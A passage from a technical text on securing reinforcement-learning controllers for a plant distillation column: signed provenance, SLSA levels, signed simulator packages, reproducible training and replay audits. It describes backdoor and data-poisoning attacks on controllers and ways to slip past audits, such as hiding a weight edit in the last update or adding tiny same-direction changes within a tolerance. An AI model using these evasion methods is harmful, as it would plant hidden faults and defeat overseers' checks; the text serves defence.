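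An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, however. If a colleague at another site removed ten days from the 500-day log before training, the shortened log has an unrelated hash and the search misses it. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) presents a tool that computes a different kind of fingerprint, based on a method called MinHash, which estimates how much two datasets A and B overlap:

similarity = (elements in both A and B) / (elements in either A or B)

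If each row counts as one element, the shortened log scores 490/500, or 98%, against the original, so an investigator would know to look at it. A copy with every reading rounded could still go undetected, because none of its rows would match.

The trustworthiness of a provenance record depends on the computer that wrote it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades how far such a record can be trusted. Build Level 1 requires that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each job, so that one job cannot influence another or access the signing key. SLSA was written for ordinary software, but Meiklejohn and colleagues apply it to machine learning by treating the data as dependencies, the training code as source code, and the training run as the build.

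Isolation would matter on a training server too. If the server kept a prepared copy of the simulator between runs to save time, an earlier job could replace that copy. The next run's record would then correctly name the approved simulator file, even though the controller had trained on something else. The level of a finished product is also independent of the levels of its inputs, so a controller from a Level 3 training service may still depend on a simulator about which nothing is known.

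### Compiled simulators and exchangeable models

Industrial simulators are often commercial programs that customers receive only in compiled form. The plant can hash the program to check whether two training runs used the same version, but its engineers cannot read the source code. The SLSA specification offers no solution for closed-source software from a malicious producer. It suggests that customers prefer vendors who back up their security claims with evidence, write a required SLSA level into the contract, or require an outside auditor's certificate. A customer who trains in a vendor's cloud service may never receive the simulator file and must then rely on the vendor to hash and sign it.

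Companies that exchange simulators often use the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). More than 280 tools support it, according to the Modelica Association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*. An FMI package, called an FMU, is a ZIP archive that can contain compiled code, which runs on the customer's computer when the simulation starts. Wolf and colleagues report that vendors usually send FMUs by email or offer them for download. An encrypted connection protects the file in transit but not on the server.

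The hash of an FMU's whole archive cannot be stored inside the archive, because adding it would change the hash. To sign an FMU from the inside, Wolf and colleagues suggest hashing each file separately, listing the hashes in one additional file and putting the signature in another. Their prototype instead places the FMU in a larger signed container. They tested it with an intact FMU, a damaged one, and one that an attacker had altered together with its stored hash. The prototype accepted only the intact FMU. The altered one would have passed a simple hash comparison, but it failed the signature check.

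This protection ends when somebody unpacks the FMU and saves it in a local library without its signature. Anyone with access to the library can then change the FMU unnoticed. The training program should therefore read the signed container and check its signature again before every run.

To investigate version 14 of the controller five years from now, the plant would need to run version 3.2 of the simulator again, but its licence may have lapsed by then. Wolf and colleagues mention that a vendor could use a certificate's expiry date to limit how long a customer may use a model. That suits a vendor who sells simulation by the hour, but it would make the customer's old records harder to check. A purchase contract could instead let the customer keep each simulator version used to train an installed controller.

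### Data that grow every day

The column adds 1,440 rows to its log each day, so a single hash of the complete log would be out of date by the next morning, and it would not show which day had changed. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes each day's rows separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. With 500 days this takes nine rounds. If a correction changes day 212, the software recalculates only that day's hash and the nine above it. An auditor can find the altered day by comparing two versions of the tree from the top down.

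Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built a system that signs datasets as well as models and supports Merkle trees along with a second method, lattice hashing. In a lattice hash the fingerprints of separate parts add up:

H(days 1–501) = H(days 1–500) + H(day 501)

Subtraction removes a day in the same way. Sentry runs on graphics processors and processed datasets up to 180 times as fast as a conventional processor. One column does not need that speed, since hashing its 127 megabytes takes well under a second. The plant benefits more from being able to locate a change and to show that the data from days 1 to 500 have not changed since they were used to train version 14.

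Plant records also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a technician finds that a sensor read two degrees too high for a month. NSA and its partners recommend that whoever changes the data sign the revision, and that the history be kept in an append-only ledger. The corrected data for that month becomes a new version, and the faulty version stays on file because an installed controller may have learned from it.

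### Checking signatures without an internet connection

Signature checking needs no internet connection, so it works well in the many plants that keep their control networks separate from the internet. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that it adds about 6 milliseconds to the time for hashing. Staff can carry the package, its signature, the certificate and the proof from the log into the plant on a memory device and check them against a public key or root certificate installed beforehand. That key or root certificate should arrive by a separate route, because an attacker who compromised a server supplying both it and the package could replace both.

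Signing through Sigstore's public log needs a connection and reveals who signed something and when. OMS also works with a company's own certificate authority, with plain key pairs and with a private copy of Sigstore, so a plant operator can keep the whole process in-house. Wolf and colleagues considered having the simulation program fetch fresh certificates from the vendor's website. This would allow regular renewal, but they note that it would not work on isolated systems and that the simulators would stop working if the vendor went bankrupt.

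A plant isolated from outside networks gets no automatic notice when a supplier withdraws a version or loses control of a signing key. Its systems will keep accepting the affected files until someone brings in an updated list of revoked versions and keys. The list could come with regular software updates, but the supplier would have to telephone the plant about an urgent recall.

Controllers may also outlive the certificates used to sign them. *One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes creating a key for a single signature and destroying it immediately afterwards, with a certificate that never expires. Archived signatures would then remain checkable without renewals. For records that must last decades, the NSA guidance also recommends signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

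### When a valid signature covers a bad file

A dishonest vendor could ship a version of the column simulator that inserts a backdoor into controllers during training, as in the Daze attack. The signature and hashes would all be valid, and the plant would train a backdoored controller without breaking any rule. The record becomes useful only after somebody discovers the fault. The vendor then cannot plausibly deny having issued the file, and every customer can search for controllers trained on it. If the vendor logs its releases publicly, it will also find it harder to send one plant a special version, because that version's hash would either be missing from the log or appear as an extra entry. A dishonest employee at an honest vendor leaves a similar trail. Wolf and colleagues recommend a personal certificate for each employee, so that the vendor can trace a bad FMU to the person who signed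 it.

False data are harder to deal with, because the attacker can act before any hash exists. If someone tampers with a temperature transmitter, the plant logs and signs the wrong temperature. Under the NSA guidance, organisations should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before they sign it on arrival, but a plausible false temperature passes such a check. Early signing still limits the attacker. Suppose an attack like CS-GBA requires 25 days of false readings from the column. If the plant signs its log only when training begins, an intruder can falsify all 25 days in one afternoon. If the logging computer signs each day's rows at midnight and stores the hashes elsewhere, the intruder has to interfere on 25 separate days, while operators watch the same readings. When the plant finds the faulty transmitter, engineers can use the daily versions to identify which controllers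 were trained on its readings and retrain them without those days.

A recent attack on ordinary software resembled the theft of a signing key. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of widely used web programming tools. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they first planted code in a store of files that TanStack's release process reused. When the next release ran, this code read a temporary login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. The provenance records named the correct repository, build service and release procedure, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the malware. Level 3 isolation would have blocked this method, but the build service did not meet that level.

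Both release runs ended in failure, yet packages appeared while they were running, and an alert for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes. A training service could raise a similar alarm whenever a signature appears in the log without a completed training run behind it. Short-lived credentials also limit how long a thief can keep signing, whereas a traditional key works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it. The log's dates then let the plant keep what it signed before the theft and re-examine only what came later.

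An insider with signing rights can sign malicious changes without stealing a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. The usual protection is to require a second person to approve every change, which the SLSA specification lists as a defence against malicious commits. This works only if nobody can bypass the approval. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that in June 2026 attackers took over the account of an employee at the software company Red Hat. They used it to submit changes outside the projects' normal history, where code review did not apply, and at least 32 infected packages were released with valid provenance.

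Personal certificates and a log that nobody can edit discourage an insider who expects an investigation, and they help investigators find everything else that person signed. But an insider who controls the training server can sign a false record. The insider makes weights with a backdoor elsewhere, then attaches a record that lists the approved simulator, data and code, with valid hashes and signatures. A colleague could discover the mismatch by repeating the 8-hour run with the listed inputs and comparing the weights, provided that the same inputs always produce the same 5,634 weights.

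## Reproducible training and the audit of a training run

In a replay audit, a colleague repeats the 8-hour run and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. This needs no special equipment, but repeating an untampered run must reproduce the recorded weights exactly, and ordinary training software does not guarantee that. Without this guarantee, the auditor cannot tell whether a difference came from tampering or from numerical rounding.

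### Similar, deterministic and bitwise reproducible

Engineers who call a training run reproducible may mean only that a rerun gives a controller of similar quality. The column controller from the rerun holds the level and saves about as much steam as the first, but its 5,634 weights are different. Similar performance is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a method works, but it is poor evidence against tampering because a backdoored controller can perform just as well.

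Deterministic training is stricter and gives the same 5,634 weights, down to the last bit, every time the program runs on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducible training also gives those weights on different hardware, such as an Apple laptop when the original run used an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU).

Researchers use "reproducibility" in different senses. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) uses it for similar results and calls exact repetition "replicability". *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses it for bit-for-bit agreement across different hardware, and notes that people often confuse this with determinism. A plant that wants reproducible training from a supplier should therefore specify in the contract which machines must produce identical files.

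### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

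Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Each unit in the column controller's second hidden layer adds up 64 products. A conventional processor may add them from first to last. A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the GPU model. Both answers are acceptable, but their last bits can differ, and if they do, their hashes will be completely different. The next update then starts from slightly different weights, so the difference can grow.

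### Where reinforcement learning varies

Because a controller in reinforcement learning learns from its own actions, a small change in the controller alters what it learns from next. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. They list the usual sources of variation:

- The program fills the network with random weights before training.
- The controller explores by taking some random actions.
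- The simulator may contain random events, such as rain on the column.
- Many algorithms store past experience and draw random samples from it for each update.
- GPU arithmetic may add numbers in a different order each time.

Parallel simulators are another source of variation between training runs. If eight copies of the column simulator run at once and the program stores their results as they arrive, a background virus scan that slows one copy can change the order of the stored experience. The program can prevent this by waiting for all eight and storing their results in a fixed order.

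Nagarajan and colleagues controlled the random choices by giving exploration, sampling and other steps separate seeded random number generators, so that an extra draw in one step would not change the numbers used in another. They also turned on the deterministic GPU mode of PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

In their 2018 experiment, they then allowed one source of variation at a time. They trained networks on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million time steps, with five runs per condition, and scored every network on 100 games.

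| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Sampling of stored experience | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Five runs are too few to rank the sources reliably. When the team compared each run's best score instead of its final one, the spread from sampling rose from 6.7% to 21.5%, largely because of one outlier. The row for GPU arithmetic matters most to an auditor. Its five runs shared every seed and setting and differed only in rounding. The rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action, after which the runs drifted apart. An auditor who repeated an honest run under these conditions would have found different weights and a noticeably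 different score.

The team also ran its deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Each machine repeated its own result exactly, but the two learning curves differed. Deterministic training was still awkward then, and the team failed to achieve it on GPUs with TensorFlow, the other major library. Most libraries now have a deterministic mode, according to Donaghy and colleagues, but it still makes results repeatable only on the same machine with the same software.

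### Recording, rerunning and comparing

In an auditable run, the training program hashes the complete state after each update and adds the hash to a list. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built for customers who pay another company to adapt a language model. The paper explains that recording the weights alone is not enough, because the next update also depends on the running averages kept by the optimiser (the code that adjusts the weights), the position of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the place reached in the data. For a learned controller, the state also includes the condition of the simulated column and any stored experience.

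The auditor loads the declared inputs, reruns the training and compares hashes after every update. If all 10,000 hashes match, so do the final weights. If the first difference appears at update 6,412, the auditor can start by examining that update.

If the trainer saves the states as well as their hashes, the auditor can start partway through the run. Each state of the column controller includes its weights and the two running averages that Adam, a common optimiser, keeps for each weight, which together take up 68 kilobytes. Saving these for all 10,000 states takes about 680 megabytes, plus whatever space the simulator's condition and the stored experience need.

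Auditors of large models use saved states to avoid a full rerun, and replay only a random sample of updates. Suppose the auditor of the column controller includes each update in the sample with a probability of 5%. This gives about 500 updates, or 24 minutes of work. The chance of missing one particular altered update is 0.95. If someone altered k updates, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so

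chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

If an auditor independently checks each of a training run's 10,000 updates with a probability of 5%, the chance of checking at least one altered update is 5% if one was altered, 40% if ten were and 95% if 60 were. The chances are almost the same if the auditor instead draws exactly 500 of the updates at random.

The trainer must not know in advance which updates will be checked, because a dishonest trainer would then cheat only on the others. In Xia and colleagues' design, the trainer first hands over a single hash that covers the entire list, and a public source of random numbers then determines the sample. Their prototype drew the random numbers locally, but still after the hash was handed over. In one test, they falsified three records in a 100-update run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The random sample exposed one, at update 35, and the audit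 stopped there. Targeted checks exposed the other two.

The formula is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may need to alter only one update. If someone swaps the weights at update 6,412, the program computes every later update correctly from the swapped weights, so replaying any of those updates matches the record. An attacker could disguise an InfrectroRL edit as the last update, and a 5% sample would miss it 19 times out of 20. An auditor can replay the last few hundred updates in every audit, but the attacker can then make the edit earlier and hope it survives the remaining training.

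Choosing suspicious-looking updates does not solve the problem either. Xia and colleagues ranked updates by sudden changes in the training error and by the size of the weight change, then sampled the top 15% more heavily. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this group contained 9 of 15 updates with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 updates that the trainer had skipped. On a smaller model, they measured the audit time needed for a 90% chance of selecting an altered update. The ranking cut this time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but raised it by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates.

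The owner of the column controller can avoid these difficulties by replaying the whole run. This takes 8 hours on one workstation and catches every altered update that changed the result. With saved states, ten identical workstations could share the work and finish in 48 minutes. Xia and colleagues found that deterministic GPU routines slowed the training of language models by 13 to 77%. At those rates, the 8-hour run would take between 9 and 14 hours.

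A mismatch does not prove tampering, because the auditor may have a newer graphics driver or the trainer may have forgotten to list a library. Saved states help to tell these cases apart. If the auditor's machine rounds differently, replays from many saved states will differ from the record. If only update 6,412 differs and the updates around it match, somebody or something changed the state at that point, and the auditor can ask who had access to the server at that minute.

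### Open-1B and the cost of identical results everywhere

An outside auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the trainer. Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, to show that an audit can still work. The training took 80,957 updates on 48 GPUs over 29.5 days. Gensyn sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Although a language model is not a plant controller, the project had to deal with nearly every source of numerical disagreement between machines, and Donaghy and colleagues describe the solutions and their overhead in detail.

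Gensyn's library, RepOps, performs each sum in one fixed order on every supported device. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how matrix multiplication can still run in parallel. Every entry of the resulting matrix is a separate sum, so the hardware can compute many entries at once, in any order. It adds the terms within each entry one after another.

Devices can also produce different results for reasons unrelated to sums. Hardware can compute a × b + c as one instruction that rounds once or as two that round twice, and compilers choose differently on different machines. RepOps always uses two instructions. Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other devices normally keep them, so RepOps replaces them everywhere. Different devices also turn the same seed into different random numbers. RepOps calculates the random number at position i directly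 from the seed and i, so the result does not depend on which device generates it or when.

The training data also needed a fixed order, since conventional software distributes it differently when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn defined one sequence for the whole run and divided it among the GPUs. It also fixed the order for adding the GPUs' results. Within a server, the software adds them in ascending order. Between servers, it adds them in fixed pairs, then adds the sums of those pairs, and so on.

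Gensyn published a hash for every update and a saved state for every hundredth. To replay one update, a single computer works through the 48 GPUs' shares in turn, adds the results in the same order, adjusts the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. Because one computer could not feasibly replay the entire run, the company proposes that many volunteers each certify individual updates. Engineering problems interrupted training several times, and after each restart Gensyn repeated some updates to confirm that their hashes matched the earlier ones.

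Reproducible training was much slower than standard training. On one server with eight GPUs, standard PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. RepOps, using the same 16-bit number format, processed 23,600, making it 12.2 times slower. Gensyn therefore trained Open-1B with a variant that does most of its multiplication in 8-bit integers. This variant was 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network connection between servers slowed standard PyTorch more. Hashing added about 6 seconds to each update, or 21% of the running time on six servers, though Gensyn expects to remove most of that by hashing on the GPU. The 8-bit variant also ended with a somewhat higher prediction error than a standard 16-bit run on the same data.

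If the same factors applied to the column controller, the 8-hour run would take about four days with the 16-bit variant and about two with the 8-bit one. An owner who retrains twice a year could accept either, but the factors may not carry over. RepOps slows small models more than large ones, because fixed-order sums leave more of the GPU idle. On the same type of GPU, Arun and colleagues measured 67% more training time for a language model with about a billion parameters and 312% more for one with 66 million. A network with 5,634 weights is far smaller, but it hardly needs a GPU. On a single processor core, which adds numbers one after another anyway, a fixed order may add very little time.

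The simulator is a bigger obstacle, because a plant cannot rewrite a compiled commercial simulator the way Gensyn could rewrite every operation in its training program. Many simulators solve equations by repeating a calculation until the remaining error is small enough. A rounding difference can make the solver stop after 12 rounds instead of 11, and the two results then differ by much more than the last bit. A plant with such a simulator can aim for deterministic training instead. It could buy two identical workstations, install the same disk image on both and give one to the auditor.

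RepOps is proprietary. An auditor who reruns an update with it relies on the same Gensyn code as the trainer, so an error in that code would affect both runs equally and the hashes would still match.

### Other ways to check a run

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that avoids most of the rewriting. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all disagreement between GPUs. The exceptions are values close to a rounding boundary, which one machine rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor copies the decision where its own machine would round differently. In tests with three GPU models, the final weights were identical. For the language model GPT-2, the records took up about 20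 megabytes per update, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions.

This method gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If n values lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ combinations of roundings and keep the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer cannot build in an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every candidate still comes from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

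Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, settles disputes between two parties who have trained the same model and obtained different results, when the customer cannot afford a third run. Both trainers send hashes of their saved states to a referee. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the trainers rerun the stretch of training before it with more closely spaced hashes until only one update remains in dispute. They then compare that update operation by operation, and the referee recomputes at most a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but two dishonest trainers who agree on a result would not trigger this procedure.

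For the column controller, 10,000 hashes would take up only 320 kilobytes, so each party could send the complete list at once. Verde could be useful when a vendor and an auditor disagree over a failed replay and a contract payment depends on the answer. But the referee would have to be able to run a step of the simulator, which Arun and colleagues did not need for language models.

Another approach accepts small differences instead of requiring exact agreement. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, ran honest replays on ten GPU models and recorded how much the gradients, the calculated directions for changing the weights, differed between machines. They set limits at three times the recorded differences, and the auditor rejects any stretch of training that exceeds them. The limits apply to the whole distribution, from the smallest differences to the largest, so averaging cannot mask a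 large change to a few weights.

A tolerance can let a planted change pass the audit. Suppose rounding makes a weight differ by up to 0.0001 between machines after one update, and the auditor accepts any difference up to that size. A dishonest trainer adds 0.00005 to one chosen weight at every update. The auditor starts each check from the trainer's own recorded state, finds a difference of 0.00005 and accepts it. After 10,000 updates the weight may have moved by as much as 0.5, which could change how the valve responds to a sensor. The additions accumulate because they all go the same way, whereas honest rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel. Xia and colleagues insist on exact agreement for this reason.

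Su and colleagues tested how far an attacker who knew their limits could push three models towards chosen wrong answers while staying within those limits. Without any check, 86 to 100% of the attempts succeeded, and with OVIG none did. An older check, which compares only the overall distance between two sets of weights, stopped every attempt on the language model when the auditor examined each update, but none when the auditor compared states 2,000 updates apart.

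These results are encouraging for the tested models, but OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimiser's running averages. Its limits may also fail after a substantial change of model or hardware. None of the tests involved reinforcement learning, where the cascading effect would make the method harder to use. Two honest runs can end up far apart if a rounding difference leads them to choose different actions, and limits wide enough to accept both would also accept larger deviations introduced by an attacker.

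Secure hardware replaces the rerun with a signed statement from the processor. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area of a chip in which even the computer's administrator cannot alter a running program, and the chip can certify which program ran there. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used one to check that a company had applied its promised privacy protections during training. Training language models entirely inside the secure area of a conventional processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on GPUs. The system therefore runs the heavy calculations on ordinary GPUs and recomputes a random sample of them in the secure area. This check again has to tolerate small differences between the results, so the system also limits the total of the differences it accepts.

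The long training time comes mostly from giving up the GPU. The column controller is small enough to train on a conventional processor, so a plant might be able to run all of the training in the secure area with only a modest slowdown. The vendor would not have to show its simulator to an auditor, and the auditor would not need identical hardware. The customer would have to trust the chip maker instead. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the secret signing key from even one chip can undo the guarantee for all customers.

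Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out the agreed calculation, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. But the proof takes a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that takes 22 minutes for one update of an image classifier on 16 pictures, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing by their own method. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof generally takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. At that rate, a proof for the 8-hour column run would take about nine years, and someone would first have to translate the simulator into a form the proof system accepts.

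| Method | Measured cost | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rounding decisions (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor | An honest auditor |
| Refereed disputes (Arun and colleagues) | At least double, since two parties train | One honest trainer |
| Tolerance (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% extra computing when auditing 5% of the run | An honest majority among the auditors, and well-chosen limits |
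| Secure processor checking GPUs (Ge and colleagues) | 4.4–14.9% extra time | The chip maker |
| Cryptographic proof | More than 1,000 times for small models (Ge and colleagues), at least 10,000 times in general (Arun and colleagues) | A correct translation of the task into the proof system |

The teams measured different models on different machines, so the overhead figures indicate only an order of magnitude. Most of these methods exist because fully rerunning a large model's training takes too much compute or because the auditor has different hardware. A plant with a small controller and a second identical workstation has neither problem, so it can replay the training run and get a more exact answer than it would by comparing results within a tolerance.

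### What a matching replay proves

A full replay that matches proves that the declared inputs, processed in the declared way, produce this controller, but not that the inputs were clean. If the vendor's simulator carries out the Daze attack, the auditor's rerun reproduces the backdoor in all 5,634 weights and the hashes match. The same is true of a poisoned log or a training library altered as in TrojanentRL, if the auditor uses the same copies. Xia and colleagues say that their system cannot detect harmful data that the trainer has declared. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that an audit does not remove biases from a model, though it shows the auditor exactly which data the model learned from.

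A sampled audit proves only that the replayed updates agree with the record. No replay checks anything beyond the trained weights, so the plant has to check the wrapper code by its signature.

Within these limits, a replay catches several attacks that signatures miss. The insider with the false record will fail it, because the approved inputs do not produce the backdoored weights. So will someone who edits the weights after training or runs extra code that the record does not mention. To pass, an attacker has to put the harmful change in a declared file. The two engineers who review that file have a chance of noticing the change if it is in the reward code or the training program, but almost no chance if it is in a compiled simulator.

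An auditor who replays the training with an agreed generator and a declared seed computes the same random numbers independently, which rules out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in them. But a trainer who picks the seed can still run the training a hundred times with different seeds and deliver the controller that best suits some hidden purpose. The parties can prevent this by sealing all other inputs first and deriving the seed from a public random number that appears afterwards.

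Some training runs start from an existing controller to save time. A replay of such a run takes the old weights as an input, so it can match perfectly even if a backdoor in them survives into the new version. The auditor therefore has to trace the controller back to a run that began with random weights, and replay every run along the way. These replays all use the approved simulator, so finding a backdoor that came from the simulator requires training a controller without it.

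## Retraining by an independent second party

If a second party retrains the controller in its own simulator, the new controller cannot pick up a backdoor from the vendor's simulator. Engineers can then compare the new controller with the vendor's. The comparison is less useful if the two training runs shared components, because a corrupted component can put the same backdoor into both controllers.

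### Degrees of independence

Two separately owned companies are not independent in this sense if both train their controllers on the same downloaded simulator. An engineer can find the overlap by comparing the two controllers' provenance records and marking every input that appears in both. The overlap can range from all of the inputs to almost none.

| What the second party does | Where one corruption can still affect both controllers | What the second party must receive |
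|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same files on another machine | Simulator, logs, reward code, training software | All the files |
| Uses its own training software with the same simulator | Simulator, and the logs used to fit it | Simulator, description of the task |
| Builds its own simulator from the same plant data | Logs and design data | Logs, design data, description of the task |
| Collects its own data as well | Description of the task | Access to the plant, description of the task |

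Rerunning the same files is the replay audit, which misses any corruption in a declared file.

A second party retrains the controller with its own training library and with new reward code based on a written description of the task. TrojanentRL, which survives retraining with the same library, would then affect only one of the two controllers. Daze could still affect both, because the attacker's action is the best one available in a simulator altered by Daze, whatever algorithm trains on it. Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on controllers trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, so their results do not show how readily another algorithm would learn the backdoor.

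A separate simulator closes this route. The second party might fit a different commercial program to the 500 days of logs, or write the column's equations itself. Falsified logs could still affect both parties, and changing the training method may not help, since *CS-GBA* targeted three offline algorithms of different types with its poisoned data. But if the fitted simulator has only a dozen adjustable constants, a false pattern confined to a 0.1-degree range would mostly average out. A transmitter that reads two degrees too high all year would still distort both simulators in the same way.

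The second party needs its own instruments for its data to be separate. If someone tampered with a transmitter on day 400, a second party that uses the transmitter's readings from days 501 to 1,000 gets the same false temperatures. Even with its own thermometers, the second party works from the same description of the task. If someone has changed the target level in that description, both controllers will hold the wrong level. But the description is short, and plant engineers can read it.

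### A precedent from compilers

A compiler translates readable source code into a file that a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to hide an attack in one. Thompson altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted a password known to the attacker. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled that code. The attacker could then restore the clean source code, and anyone who compiled it with the existing compiler would get the corrupted compiler again.

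Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence that uses an unrelated second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the check has two steps:

1. The engineer translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting file differs from the suspect one, because two compilers produce different machine code, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
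2. The engineer uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is honest, the output matches it bit for bit.

Wheeler proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means the suspect file corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers. GCC, a large, widely used compiler, matched. A small Lisp compiler with a planted attack did not match, as expected.

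Several of the method's strengths carry over to controllers. The second compiler can be slow and unsuitable for everyday use, and a reference controller can waste some steam. An attacker has to corrupt both compilers with exactly the same effect, usually without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. A plant can gain the same advantage by choosing its second party after the vendor delivers the controller and keeping the choice confidential.

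The exact comparison used for compilers does not work for controllers. Source code determines what a compiler should produce from a given input, but many different sets of 5,634 weights could "hold the level and save steam". Engineers therefore have to compare behaviour and accept some differences. Wheeler considered accepting small differences between compiled files, but warned that showing them to be harmless can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have chosen them. The compiler check also covers only one input, the source code, whereas two controllers have to agree across all combinations of 20 sensor readings.

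An exact check of the training software alone is still conceivable. The parties could agree in writing on the update rule, the order of every addition and the random-number generator, and the second party could write its own program from that description. With the same simulator and seed, both programs should produce the same 5,634 weights. A match would rule out a backdoor that only one program inserts, but the check would not detect a corrupted simulator.

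### What agreement proves

Even if the two controllers behave alike in every test, the plant's operators can rule out a backdoor in either one only if the training runs shared no corrupted component, the tests included the states in which a backdoor would act, and no attacker compromised both parties.

Two parties can easily overlook software they share. If each chooses the most popular library, they will choose the same one. Vyas and colleagues describe developers who take standard implementations from public repositories and change as little as possible, because small changes often harm performance. Liu and colleagues say that downloading ready-made environments and opponents is common.

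Separate teams can also make the same mistakes without sharing any files. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a program to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 programs, written with different AI models in three programming languages, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

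These were accidental faults, but they matter for retraining in two ways. If both parties misread the task in the same way, their agreement is not evidence that they understood it. Both parties may also use the same AI model to write their simulators or reward code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve AI models and 224 programming problems, notes that most earlier research on AI-written code measured correctness and variety, neither of which shows whether programs fail independently.

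A component shared by both parties can make it much more likely that both controllers are corrupted, as a rough calculation shows. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each party independently, the chance of corrupting both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the parties also share a simulator that has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both controllers are affected rises to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the simulator.

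The tests' coverage is a harder problem. Suppose engineers feed all 720,000 logged rows to both controllers and the valve settings never differ by more than three percentage points. If the rows were independent random draws, a standard statistical rule would put the true rate of larger differences below 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of rows. Here that is one row in 240,000, or about one every five and a half months of operation. Neighbouring rows are similar, so the real bound is weaker. More importantly, the bound does not rule out a trigger that never occurs in the log.

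Perfect agreement in a simulator is weak evidence that controllers will agree in conditions it doesn't model, such as a cold start-up. For *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained controllers from different seeds on the same demonstrations. They then used formal verification, which checks every state a controller can reach in a modelled environment, to find controllers that behaved identically there. Some of these still relied on different inputs, and such controllers can act differently when conditions depart from the model.

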